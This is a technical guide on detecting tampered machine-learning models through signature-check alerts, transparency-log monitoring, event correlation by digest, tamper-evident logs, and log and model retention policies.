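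A company that discovers a suspicious model cannot check its weights the way LiteLLM checked its package. A Python package is mostly source code, so staff can compare it with a commit months later, but retraining a model does not reproduce its weights. Unless job 5521 recorded the digest of its output when it finished, nobody could later show that the weights registered as version 7 were the ones the job produced.

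## Which events should raise an alert?

The records described so far would give the example company many thousands of entries a day, nearly all from ordinary work. Staff need alerts for the few that require action. The table below gives each alert one of two urgency levels: a page, which is a call or message that reaches the person on duty within minutes at any hour, or a ticket, which waits until the next working day.

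| Symptom | Logs needed | Common innocent causes | Urgency | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed bytes under a valid version | Signature checks, storage writes | A download stopped early, or somebody edited a file after signing | Page | Save the altered file, then list every server that received the same digest |
| Unexpected signing identity | Signature checks, release-job log | The signing job moved to another branch | Page if the signer is outside the company, otherwise ticket | Hold the version and ask the owner of the signing job |
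| Logged signature that the company did not make | Transparency log, release-job log | An engineer signed a test by hand | Page | Suspend the job's right to sign and search for the signed digest |
| Signature that has disappeared | Signature checks, storage writes | A copying script left out model.sig | Ticket if the files match an approved digest, otherwise page | Compute the files' digests and find out who deleted the signature |
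| Load with no earlier successful check of the same digest | Load events, signature checks | The pod lacked the label that starts the check | Ticket if the registry lists the digest as approved, otherwise page | Take the server out of service and check its files |
| Registry write with no build | Registry changes, training log | An engineer uploaded a model by hand | Page if servers can already load it, otherwise ticket | Block the version and ask for the reason |
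| New bytes without a new version | Storage writes, registry changes | Somebody corrected the configuration in place | Page if the version is approved, otherwise ticket | Save both copies, then restore the old one |
| Alias moved backwards | Registry changes, release log | The company undid a faulty release | Page if the company had withdrawn the older version, otherwise ticket | Confirm the move with the person who started it |
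| Loader that starts a shell or contacts an unknown host | Operating-system records, network logs | A library compiled code or looked for updates | Page | Cut the machine off from the network but leave it running |
| Check switched from enforce to warn | Policy changes, signature checks | An administrator was dealing with an outage | Page unless an approved change covers it | Restore enforce mode and recheck the models that started in between |
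| Log source that falls silent | Heartbeats (regular status messages), changes to logging settings | A disk filled up or a credential expired | Page for a shared log or a changed setting, ticket for a single machine | Copy any logs still on the machine, then find out why they stopped |
| Familiar model name with a new owner | Download events | The publisher moved the model to another account | Page if a job has already used the files, otherwise ticket | Stop further downloads and compare digests with the earlier copy |

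In two rows, the urgency depends on whether the files match an approved digest. An attacker who controls the storage bucket can delete version 7's signature, but cannot alter the files without changing their digest from 7be1. If the signature is missing but the digest is still 7be1, the files are intact and the problem can wait until morning.

### How many alarms are false?

Attacks on a company's models are rare. If they are rare enough, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on alert screening, credits Axelsson with setting out this problem, known as the base-rate fallacy.

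In this invented example, a company's servers load models 20,000 times a day, or 7.3 million times a year, and one attack a year affects 20 of those loads.

| | Alert on every failed check | Alert only on changed bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Loads that fail for innocent reasons | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| False alarms a year | 3,650 | 73 |
| Alarms caused by the attack | 20 | 20 |
| Share of alarms that are real | About 0.5% | About 22% |

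If every failure raised an alert, staff would get ten false alarms a day all year, and the attack would add 20 more that look much the same. Alerting only on changed bytes would remove 98% of the false alarms, but the company would then miss an attacker who signed a poisoned model under another identity, because those files match their manifest. If attacks happened only once every ten years, about 3% of the changed-bytes alarms would be real.

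Actual security teams work with worse odds than 0.5%. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U, 2026) cites measurements from an operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% corresponded to real attacks. Another 49% correctly detected activity that turned out to have a business reason.

The company can reduce the work further by grouping failed loads with the same altered digest into one alert. All 20 loads in the attack received the same altered files, so they produce one alert. Suppose 60 of the 73 innocent failures came from two files that staff edited after signing, and the other 13 from downloads that stopped at different points. The edited files produce two alerts and the broken downloads produce 13. Staff then have 16 alerts to investigate in a year instead of 93.

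The share of real alerts falls from 22% to about 6% because one attack was counted 20 times in the 22%. The staff are still better off. A better measure is the number of investigations needed to find an attack, which is at most 16 here.

Grouping by observed digest has two weaknesses. First, an attacker could spread an attack over 20 alerts by changing one byte in each copy. The company can counter this by also grouping on the expected digest, 7be1. Second, a verifier usually stops before reading the model's files if an earlier step fails, so a check that could not reach the trust root has no observed digest. The company can group those failures by cause and hour.

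In early 2025, builds began to fail because npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, had changed its signing keys. Older versions of Corepack, a tool that installs package managers, did not have the new keys (Vercel, *"Cannot Find Matching Keyid" Errors or "Corepack/PNPM Not Found" on GitHub Actions*, 2025). A company with hundreds of affected builds would have wanted one alert about a missing key rather than hundreds about possible tampering.

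### How often signatures fail in practice

Public registries have had failure rates far above the hypothetical 0.05%. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues checked signatures on Java packages, Python packages, container images and Hugging Face models (*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, 2024). Shittu, Sadik and colleagues followed 71,694 GitHub users through 16 million commits and separately examined signatures that developers made with their own keys (*Analysis of Commit Signing on Github*, 2026).

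| Source of signatures | Period | Valid signatures | Most common cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java) | 2023 | 72.9% | Expired public key |
| PyPI (Python) | 2023 | 48.4% | Missing public key |
| Hugging Face | 2023 | 23.9% | Unknown, because the hub does not publish users' keys |
| Docker Hub | 2023 | 100% | None, because the signing tool prevents bad signatures |
| GitHub, developers' own keys | Users' full history | About seven in eight | Key never uploaded to GitHub |

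Very few of the explained failures involved changed files. In 2023, problems with public keys accounted for more than 99% of failures on Maven Central and PyPI. Only 0.2% of Maven Central's signatures were themselves bad, a category that includes signing the wrong file by mistake. That is still 200 times the 0.001% in the invented example, so a company should measure its own rate before relying on such a low figure.

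The Hugging Face result rests on a small sample. Only about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits in 2023 were signed, and 296 of those had valid signatures. These signatures covered individual changes to a repository. There is no comparable measurement for signatures on complete models in the OpenSSF format.

PyPI has since dropped the old signatures, in May 2023, and PyPI (2024) announced that it would accept the new signed attestations only if they pass a check at upload. A PyPI attestation that fails later therefore deserves more attention than a failed signature did in 2023. The example company can get the same benefit by having its registry reject any version whose signature does not verify. Signing mistakes would then be caught at registration, and a failure on a server would have fewer innocent explanations.

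Models from outside publishers will fail signature checks more often than the company's own. If a quarter of the publishers manage their keys as badly as those on Maven Central did, the same few models will fail at every load. The company can avoid these repeated failures by checking each outside model once, when it arrives, and then signing the approved copy with its own key.

### Page on every failure, or use tiers?

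Some security products treat any failed signature check as an emergency. Palo Alto Networks' *Invalid artifact signature detected in registry* describes a rule for container images that rates every failure "critical", although the rule's description mentions a corrupt file as a possible cause.

Staff often cannot tell an accident from an attack until they have looked, so it is hard to sort events into urgent and non-urgent tiers beforehand. Attackers can also exploit tiers. If a missing signature only creates a ticket, an attacker can delete the signature and have until morning before anyone investigates. Attacks can also be short. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials to publish malicious packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, so a review on the next working day would usually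 have come too late.

The argument for tiers is that people stop reading alerts that are nearly always false. A company with three failed checks a year can page someone for each one, but at a company with ten a day, the person on duty will be dismissing the alerts unread by the second week.

But tiers based only on the type of alert work poorly. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested ways of ranking alerts on eight datasets from one company network and four test networks. Ranking matters because of the volume of alerts. In the company network, six rules of the monitoring tool Falco raised 15,060 alerts in one week. The researchers scored each method by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Ranking by the rule's severity level averaged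 0.72, with large differences between datasets.

A combination of five signals averaged 0.92. The signals were severity, the number of recent alerts on the same machine or user, the number of different rules that triggered them, how rare each kind of alert was, and whether the alerts came at irregular times. The alerts came from general security tools, not model signature checks, so the scores may differ for models. But the method needs no training data and very little computing power, and it works well with linked records. On 9 March, somebody overwrote version 7's chat template outside any job, and a signature check failed on the same file 14 minutes later. If a server then contacted an unknown host, three different alerts about one model within an hour would justify paging someone, whatever the severity of each alert. Thirty alerts of one kind might only mean that a download keeps failing.

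Tiers are the better choice for a company with 20,000 loads a day, as long as an attacker cannot lower an alert's urgency by deleting a file. The table therefore bases the urgency of a missing signature on the digest.

Exceptions need as much care as tiers. When a rule raises too many false alarms, staff usually tell it to ignore the innocent case. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules, and found that its maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. The researchers estimate that 86.7% of exceptions are still in force three years later. Many are easy to abuse, since 64.1% of those based on a file's path would also cover any program given the right file name, which takes no special privileges.

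A tool at the example company keeps leaving unsigned ".tmp" files in the model's folder. Exempting one file's digest from alerts is safer than ignoring every unsigned file with that ending, because the exemption covers only those exact bytes. An attacker could get a script past the broader rule by giving it a name that ends in ".tmp". The exemption should also have an owner and an expiry date.

### A new signer or a missing signature

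Alerting on an unexpected signer means first deciding what counts as the same signer. Santos-Grueiro tested a rule on 165 npm and PyPI packages that had at least two releases with keyless signatures. The rule compared each release's signing identity with earlier ones and raised an alert for 125 of the packages (75.8%), mostly because the certificate names the Git branch or tag as well as the workflow. A project that signs each release from a new tag, such as "v7" and then "v8", appears to have a new signer every time. When the rule ignored branches and tags, it raised alerts for only 23 packages (13.9%).

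Ignoring branches altogether could miss an attacker who runs the genuine workflow from their own branch. Santos-Grueiro suggests comparing the repository and the workflow file, accepting any tag, and still comparing branch names for projects that sign from maintenance branches. In one sample, accepting any tag but still comparing branch names reduced alerts from 690 to 232.

Even a well-tuned rule of this kind would have missed the 12 reconstructed attacks, because none of the 41 malicious releases had a keyless signature to compare. An alert on missing signatures does better. The package manager pnpm has an optional setting that refuses a release if an earlier one had stronger evidence of its origin, such as a provenance attestation. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, this setting flagged 17 of the 41 releases, from five of the 12 attacks. It missed the other seven attacks because the packages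 they hit had never published such evidence.

Honest maintainers also drop signatures. Of 188 packages that had published provenance or an attestation, 19 later issued a stable release without it. With no exemptions configured, the pnpm setting blocked the latest version of 1.6% of popular packages and 7.6% of recently updated ones. Of the 16 failures among the popular packages, 14 came from blocking a single release, a security fix for the semver package that a maintainer had published by hand.

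The example company is in a better position because it makes its own rules. If the release job has signed every version since version 1, a version without its signature is unusual. For outside models, a delay may help more than an alert. Waiting one day before installing a new release would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, regardless of their signatures.

Neither alert works if the attacker can produce a valid signature. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of npm packages that attackers published through the projects' own automated release systems, and the pnpm rule flagged none of them. VentureBeat reports that an npm worm could sign the packages it infected and give them valid provenance. The company has to check the transparency log to catch signatures that are genuine but unauthorized.

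### Watching a transparency log

Sigstore tells model signers to watch its public log, called Rekor, for their own identity. The tool for this is rekor-monitor, which Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs* describes. In the example there, it runs once an hour:

1. It reads the checkpoint it saved on its last run, which records the log's size and a digest that covers every entry up to that point.
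2. It fetches the current checkpoint and checks a proof that the log still contains all the old entries, unchanged and in the same order.
3. It searches the new entries for the identities on the company's list. For signatures made with an ordinary key, it can search for the key's fingerprint.
4. It reports any matches by email or as an issue on GitHub, and saves the new checkpoint.

The example company's list would contain the release job's identity and the provider that confirms it. On 3 March, the monitor would report the signature on version 7. Because that signature is legitimate, the company also needs to compare each match with the release job's own log. A signature at 02:10 on a night when no job ran should trigger a page.

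The experience of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, with a similar system shows why this last step matters. Certificate Transparency is a set of public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Cloudflare emails customers when a certificate for their domain appears in one of these logs, and more than 650,000 domains use the service. But Cloudflare itself renews many of those certificates, up to six times a year each, and every renewal triggered an email. One customer turned the service off everywhere and admitted that they had stopped reading the emails by then, according to Yang and Nakarikanti in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*.

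Cloudflare's solution was to check each log entry against its own records and send an email only if there was no match. A preliminary version of each certificate enters the log before Cloudflare receives the final one, so a record made when the final one arrives would be too late. Yang and Nakarikanti describe how Cloudflare now records a digest of the certificate's public key when it creates the key, before anything reaches the log. The example company's release job should likewise write its own record before it signs, or the monitor may find the signature first and raise a false alarm.

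Noise had also contributed to missed alerts at Cloudflare itself. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public Cloudflare service. All twelve appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, from outsiders. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists three failures: the company's system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, it did not filter out enough routine certificates, and Cloudflare had not turned on alerts for all its domains because of the resulting noise. Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them.

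In December 2025, companies still had to run rekor-monitor themselves. Trail of Bits, a security firm, was preparing the tool for production use. Its *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a ready-made workflow that any GitHub user can run, and mentions a hosted service with email alerts as a possible next step. Red Hat explains that, for companies with a private log, the monitor publishes measurements that other software can turn into alerts, for example when the proof in step 2 fails.

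The monitor cannot find a signature that never entered the log, so the company's servers must also reject signatures that lack a log proof.

### When an expected event is missing

Most alerts start from a logged event, but some of the worst problems don't produce one. A server that skips its signature check logs no failure, and neither does a machine after an attacker stops its logging program. The company can detect these cases only if it knows which events to expect and notices when they are missing.

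When a load event arrives, a central program should look for a successful signature check of the same digest. If it finds none, it should wait a few minutes before raising an alert, because events from different systems can arrive out of order. A successful check on another server is good evidence that the bytes are genuine, as long as the loading program computed the digest itself. The company should still open a ticket to find out why the loading server skipped its own check.

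Each machine that sends logs can also send a heartbeat every minute, and five missing heartbeats in a row can trigger an alert. Clusters routinely shut down machines, so the central program should first check in Kubernetes whether the machine still exists. If 200 machines stop sending heartbeats at the same time, the fault is probably in the system that collects their logs, so the program should send one page instead of opening 200 tickets.

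A heartbeat proves only that the logging program is running. It will continue even if somebody has narrowed a filter so that storage writes no longer appear. A daily test can reveal this. The company writes a harmless file to the model bucket and expects a storage event, then has a test server fetch a small model with one altered byte and expects a failed check and an alert. If any of these is missing, some part of the chain is broken. Tests should cover every kind of event that matters. For example, a test certificate for an IP address would have exposed the first of Cloudflare's three failures.

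A stopped log monitor should also trigger an alert, because the lack of reports could otherwise be mistaken for a lack of unexpected signatures. Each run should leave a record even if it finds nothing. Sigstore's example workflow keeps its saved checkpoint for 14 days by default, so after a longer gap the monitor may have no earlier checkpoint to compare with the current one.

### When a loader starts a shell

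Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, has published the most detailed set of alerts for machines that process models and datasets. Elastic Security Labs matched its existing rules to the stages of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face and recommends watching for four outcomes:

| Outcome | Example of a rule | What it would mean for a model server |
|---|---|---|
| A worker starts a shell, a downloader or a decoder | Payload Downloaded via Curl or Wget by Web Server | The serving program fetches a file with a command-line tool |
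| A program collects credentials | Environment Variable Secret Collection | Something on the server searches for passwords and tokens |
| Somebody uses those credentials | Kubernetes Rapid Secret GET Activity Against Multiple Objects | The server's account reads many of the cluster's secrets in quick succession |
| A program contacts an unusual destination | GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain | The serving program connects to a host it has never needed |

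Elastic Security Labs advises against trusting a program completely just because it is approved. In the July intrusion, the attacker's commands ran inside a legitimate worker, under that worker's account. A company that silenced every alert from its model servers because they sometimes start compilers or install packages would also have silenced the alerts on those commands. Elastic suggests making exceptions for particular noisy actions, based on which program started them and what the machine is for, and keeping the alerts on credentials and connections.

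Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* rule does not alert on connections to a list of familiar hosts, which includes huggingface.co, github.com and pypi.org. This rule alone would probably have missed the credential stealer that JFrog found in November 2026, which uploaded stolen data to Hugging Face. A model server has far fewer legitimate destinations than a developer's laptop, so the example company can use a much shorter list. If its servers fetch models only from the company's own storage, even a connection to Hugging Face is worth an alert.

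These recommendations come from Elastic, a vendor that benefits if customers turn on more of its rules. Elastic tested part of its system by replaying the intrusion with public information and made-up data. It gives no false-alarm rates and does not claim to cover every variant the attacker tried. The four outcomes are still a sensible starting point, since they agree with what researchers found when they traced malicious models during loading.

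None of the rules Elastic lists for the intrusion covers model signatures, registry changes or models loaded without a check. The company would have to write those alerts itself.

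## How should the records be linked, protected and kept?

An alert usually starts with one event, such as a failed signature check. To find out what happened, staff need the other events involving the same model, linked by a correlation key and unaltered.

### Joining the four events

The table shows the values that could link the example company's events, from the download of the base model to a normal load of version 7.

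| Event | Model digest | Revision or version | Job or pod | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download, 2 March | b82f | Revision a41c | Job 5521 | t-19 |
| Registration, 3 March | 7be1 | Version 7 | Job 5521 | r-08 |
| Signature check, 5 March | 7be1 | Version 7 | Pod serve-51d8 | Not recorded |
| Load, 5 March | 7be1 | Version 7 | Pod serve-51d8 | Not recorded |

The digest 7be1 joins the last three events and is the most reliable correlation key.

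The download has the digest b82f because fine-tuning turned the base model into a new one. Job 5521 links the download to the registration, but this link is weaker because a training job may download several models and use only one. The provenance attestation for version 7 confirms the link by listing revision a41c as the starting point.

The remaining keys help with other searches. If somebody steals token t-19, searching for that token will find every download that used it, whatever the model. Kubernetes may reuse a pod's name, so searching by name can lead to the wrong server. The events should therefore also include the unique identifier that Kubernetes gives each pod.

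All systems must compute the model's digest in the same way, because two systems that use different methods will get different digests for identical files. CoSAI describes hashing a small model as a whole, a larger one file by file and a very large one in portions. The company should choose one method, name it in each event and record the digest of every file.

### When the digest changes

A legitimate change to a model's files also changes its digest and breaks the link to earlier events.

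| Change | Effect on the digest | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Packing the model into a container image | The image has its own digest, even if the files inside are the same | The image's digest and the model's digest |
| Splitting or joining weights files | The files have new digests, although the weights are the same numbers | The old and new lists of files |
| Quantization | The weights are different, often under the same model name | The original's digest, the tool and its settings |
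| Encryption | Encrypting the same file twice normally produces different bytes | The digests before and after encryption |
| Merging two models | The result has two parents | The digests of both parents |

In each case, the program that makes the change can repair the link by recording the parent digest, which is the digest of the model it started from. If the company quantized version 7 to run it on cheaper hardware, the event might look like this:

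```
event              model_conversion
time               2026-03-12 13:20:44 UTC
job                5610
operation          quantization to 4 bits
tool               converter 2.3, package digest 9a17
settings           digest 0c5e
parent             7be1 (support-model, version 7)
result             d5a8 (3.9 GB)
```

A search for 7be1 will now also find the quantized copy. Without this event, a server that loaded d5a8 would appear to be running an unknown model. A parent digest doesn't help when an event contains only a name.

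Cesarano and Monperrus describe a case in which such links were missing for a dataset. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a set of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but nobody could list those models automatically because no software connected them to it.

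The parent field must allow several values. A distilled model, which learns by imitating another model, depends on both that model and the dataset used for the imitation. An adapter, a small set of extra weights, works properly only with the exact base model it was trained for. If the example company used an adapter, the load event would need the digests of both the adapter and its base model.

### Clocks that disagree

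Staff also need to put the linked events in order. On 9 March, somebody overwrote version 7's chat template at 06:48:17, and a signature check failed on gpu-node-31 at 07:02:31. If that machine's clock had been 15 minutes slow, it would have recorded the failure at 06:47:31. The altered template would have seemed to reach the server before anyone altered it, and staff might have looked for a second attacker.

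*Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) requires US federal agencies to synchronize their clocks with a traceable time source. Each event should also include the time the central log received it, because a sudden change in the usual delay can reveal a faulty clock. Accurate times are necessary because entries in a log file may not be in order. For example, AWS warns that events in CloudTrail's log files do not appear in any specific order.

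Linking records by direct references between events is safer than matching them by time. The load event on 5 March includes the ID of signature check v-2207, so staff can match the two even if the clocks differ.

### Existing event formats

If the example company invented its own format for these events, other programs would need a converter to read them. Four existing formats cover parts of the work.

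CDEvents describes the steps of a software delivery pipeline, such as publishing an artifact or deploying a service. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) gives security products common names for users, files, processes and network addresses. The other two formats, the in-toto attestation and the SLSA verification summary, are for signed statements rather than ordinary log entries. OMS signatures already use the in-toto attestation. The SLSA verification summary is an in-toto attestation that gives the result of checking an artifact against a policy.

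| Format | Best use for the example model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CDEvents | Registration and release of version 7 | No standard event for loading a model into memory |
| OCSF | Downloads, storage writes, loads and operating-system records | Model settings such as trust_remote_code need extra fields |
| in-toto attestation | Provenance and conversions | Awkward for events without an artifact, such as a failed download |
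| SLSA verification summary | Completed signature checks | The result can be only "passed" or "failed" |

The weakness of the SLSA summary matters because a log must also show when a check did not happen. The summary is still useful because it is signed and records the verifier, the policy, the time and the artifact, so another system can rely on the result without repeating the check.

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that in-toto and SLSA assume each artifact has one parent and that the same inputs always give the same output. The first criticism seems too strong, since SLSA's provenance format includes a list of inputs, which could include both parents of a merged model. But the format has no standard way to mark which input was the teacher model and which was the dataset, so companies that exchange attestations would have to agree on one themselves.

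OCSF is probably the best choice for the company's everyday log, because security tools already use it and staff can search model events alongside logins and network connections. In-toto suits claims that customers or other companies need to check. The log entry can contain the in-toto attestation's digest, as the registry event for version 7 does.

The company should keep the original event as well as the converted one, whichever format it chooses. In August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a reference design for federal logging. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* reports CISA's warning that processing can weaken a record if only the processed copy is kept. CISA applies the same principle to AI tools that summarize or rank alerts: it treats their output as derived data and wants agencies to preserve the link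 to the original record.

### Protecting the log from an intruder

An intruder with administrator rights on the cluster could delete the records of the attack or change the name in them. The company should therefore send every event within seconds to a separate cloud account with different administrators. The cluster's machines should be able to add events there but not change or delete them. An intruder on gpu-node-31 could still send false events but not alter those the machine had already sent.

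Write-once storage also protects the log from the separate account's administrators by locking each file for a fixed period. In the strict mode of S3's Object Lock, nobody can delete a locked file before the period ends, including the account's owner. In a looser mode, anyone with a special permission can remove the lock, including an intruder who has obtained that permission. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that ransomware groups deleted backups from cloud storage in 2025. It recommends immutable storage for backups, and log archives need the same protection.

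The company can also make changes detectable with a hash chain, in which each entry contains the digest of the entry before it. Here is a chain of three entries from 9 March:

| Entry | Content | Previous digest | Digest of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 06:48:17, j.lindqvist overwrote the chat template | 0000 | 51af |
| 2 | 07:02:31, gpu-node-31 refused to start version 7 | 51af | b0c6 |
| 3 | 07:03:05, the alert system paged the person on duty | b0c6 | 27e9 |

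Suppose an intruder changes the name in entry 1 to "release-job". The digest of entry 1 becomes f318, but entry 2 still contains 51af, so the two no longer match. The intruder can repair the chain by recomputing all three digests, but this changes the last one from 27e9 to 8d04. The company will notice only if it saved 27e9 somewhere else. The saved digest also lets the company detect a missing entry at the end. If the intruder deletes entry 3, the other two still form a valid chain, but it ends in b0c6 instead of 27e9.

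The company should therefore copy the latest digest to another account every few minutes. An intruder who controls the log can still rewrite any entries added since the last copy. CloudTrail has an optional feature that writes a signed file of log digests every hour and links it to the previous file. Vought's scale for rating federal logging systems requires regular hashing at the "Advanced" level and above.

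A Merkle tree, the structure behind Sigstore's public log, makes it easier to prove that a single entry is genuine. For the same three entries, the calculation has three steps:

1. Compute a digest of each entry: 3c10, 77ab and e25f.
2. Combine 3c10 and 77ab into a new digest, 90d4.
3. Combine 90d4 and e25f into the root digest, a6b8.

With a hash tree, the company can prove to a customer that entry 3 is in the log by showing the entry and the digest 90d4. The customer computes the entry's digest, e25f, combines it with 90d4 and compares the result with a root digest received earlier. The customer doesn't need to see entries 1 and 2, which may contain an employee's name. To prove entry 1 with a hash chain, the company would also have to show every later entry. A chain is simpler and is enough if only the company checks its log, but a tree is worth the extra work if outsiders need to check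 individual entries.

These methods protect an event only after it reaches the log, so if a compromised server reports a false digest, the log will preserve the false digest.

### How long intrusions stay unnoticed

A company needs to keep its records for at least as long as an intruder might go unnoticed. Kutscher reports that in 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, the median intrusion lasted 14 days before detection, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers got jobs under false identities. Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor for network devices, stayed for nearly 400 days.

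Suppose an attacker replaced the base model on the hub on 2 March, shortly before the example company downloaded it, and the hub disclosed this 120 days later, on 30 June. A log that keeps events for 90 days would reach back only to 1 April, so it would be missing the first 30 days after the replacement, including the download, the registration of version 7 and its first load.

The same calculation for Mandiant's figures gives these gaps:

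| Time before detection | 90-day log | 180-day log | One-year log | 30-month log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | None | None | None | None |
| 122 days | 32 days lost | None | None | None |
| About 400 days | 310 days lost | 220 days lost | 35 days lost | None |

The first two rows use medians, so half of the intrusions in each group lasted longer. A log that keeps exactly 122 days would have lost the beginning of about half the espionage and IT-worker cases. Those lost days are the most valuable because they would show how the intruder got in.

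Mandiant's cases are general intrusions, and no comparable figures exist for tampered models. A poisoned model could well stay unnoticed for longer, since a backdoor isn't visible in its weights. The company may also depend on somebody else to discover the tampering, as in 48% of Mandiant's investigations the organisation did not find the first evidence itself.

The company should stop all automatic deletion of records as soon as it suspects an intrusion. Otherwise, a log kept for 90 days will lose its oldest day of evidence each day that staff investigate.

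### Microsoft's missing logs

An important question went unanswered after a major theft in 2023 because the logs had expired. A Chinese hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 had obtained one of the company's signing keys and used it to forge login tokens and read the email of US government officials.

Security Affairs' *Chinese cyberspies obtained Microsoft signing key from Windows crash dump* quotes Microsoft's probable explanation, from September 2023, of how the hackers got the key. A system had crashed in April 2021, and the automatic crash record had accidentally included the key. The hackers had then taken over the account of an engineer with access to that record. But Microsoft no longer had logs with specific evidence of the theft "due to log retention policies".

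Microsoft weakened this explanation in March 2024, when it updated *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) to acknowledge that investigators had not found a crash record containing the key. The US Cyber Safety Review Board later reported that Microsoft still did not know how the group had stolen the key, according to Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024).

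According to Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update*, the hackers may have had the key for more than two years before they were discovered in June 2023. Logs kept for one year would have lost any events from April 2021 long before then, but logs kept for 30 months would still have contained them. Longer retention might not have helped, however, because the systems involved may never have recorded the theft.

### What the rules require

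US rules on retention have recently become less strict. In 2021, memorandum M-21-31 required federal agencies to keep most logs for 30 months. Elastic's *From M-21-31 to M-26-14* explains that the logs had to be in active storage for 12 of those months and could be in cheaper "cold" storage for the other 18. Full recordings of network traffic were an exception because of their size. Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023) gives their retention period as 72 hours.

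The Government Accountability Office found in December 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the deadline for the highest logging level in the older memorandum, M-21-31, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). On 22 May 2026, Vought, who directs the White House budget office, rescinded M-21-31 and replaced it with M-26-14. He wrote that storing vast amounts of data without a clear use had been neither practical nor cost-effective for most agencies.

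Agencies must now keep their logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Retrieval can involve extra steps, such as copying files back from an archive. The memorandum is inconsistent about how long logs must be searchable. Its minimum requirements specify six months, but its rating scale requires only three months at the "Advanced" level, which agencies must reach by mid-2027.

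M-26-14 also requires logs of which data somebody accessed, changed or destroyed. For an agency's models, this would include reading and overwriting the weights. The rules cover systems that contractors run for an agency, but not national security systems. The example company would have to follow them only if it ran version 7 for an agency.

The EU's AI Act has logging rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify a risk or a substantial modification. Providers, who develop the systems, must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for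 deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 European Union amendment set them to start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A high-risk system already in use on the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

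A customer-service model like version 7 would probably not count as high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 does not mention digests, signature checks or registry changes. It specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result, but they need not record the model's version. A company could therefore comply and still not know which weights produced a match.

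### What retention costs

Records about models are small. If the example company records 100,000 events a day at 2 KB each, it produces 200 MB a day, or 73 GB a year, which is about the size of five copies of version 7. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, storing a year of events costs about $1.50 a month, and storing 30 months of events costs about $3.65 a month.

Operating-system records take up much more space. If they are 100 times as large, a year of them comes to 7.3 TB and costs about $146 a month to store at the same price. Log-search platforms usually cost far more than plain storage, so the company can keep operating-system records searchable for six months, then move them to cheaper storage and delete them after a year or two.

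The company should keep the download, signature, registry, conversion and load events until at least a year after the last server stops using the model or anything made from it. Suppose version 7 stays in use until March 2028. If the company kept every event for only one year, it would delete the record of the base model's download in March 2027, while its servers were still loading version 7.

### Keeping the files as well

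A digest can show that two files are identical, but nobody can reconstruct a file from its digest. If the company deleted version 7 and later learned that the base model had contained a backdoor, it could not test whether the backdoor had survived fine-tuning, and retraining would not recreate version 7.

The company should therefore keep the files of every model it approved or loaded, the base models, and any altered files that failed a check. Keeping the original weights also lets staff repeat a conversion. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest using digests to recheck repeatable steps such as quantization, and relying on attestations only for the training itself. For the example company, this would mean quantizing version 7 again with the recorded tool and settings, and checking that the result's digest is d5a8.

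Twelve 14 GB versions a year come to 168 GB, which costs about $3.36 a month to store at the assumed price. Storing each file under its digest saves space, because versions with the same tokenizer share one copy. But keeping everything could be too expensive for a company that trains much larger models and saves a checkpoint every hour. Such a company could keep only the checkpoints that a job restarted from or used to make a release.

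The archive will contain malicious files, so no model server should be able to read from it. If the company encrypts the archive, it must keep the decryption keys for as long as it keeps the files.

### Secrets and personal data

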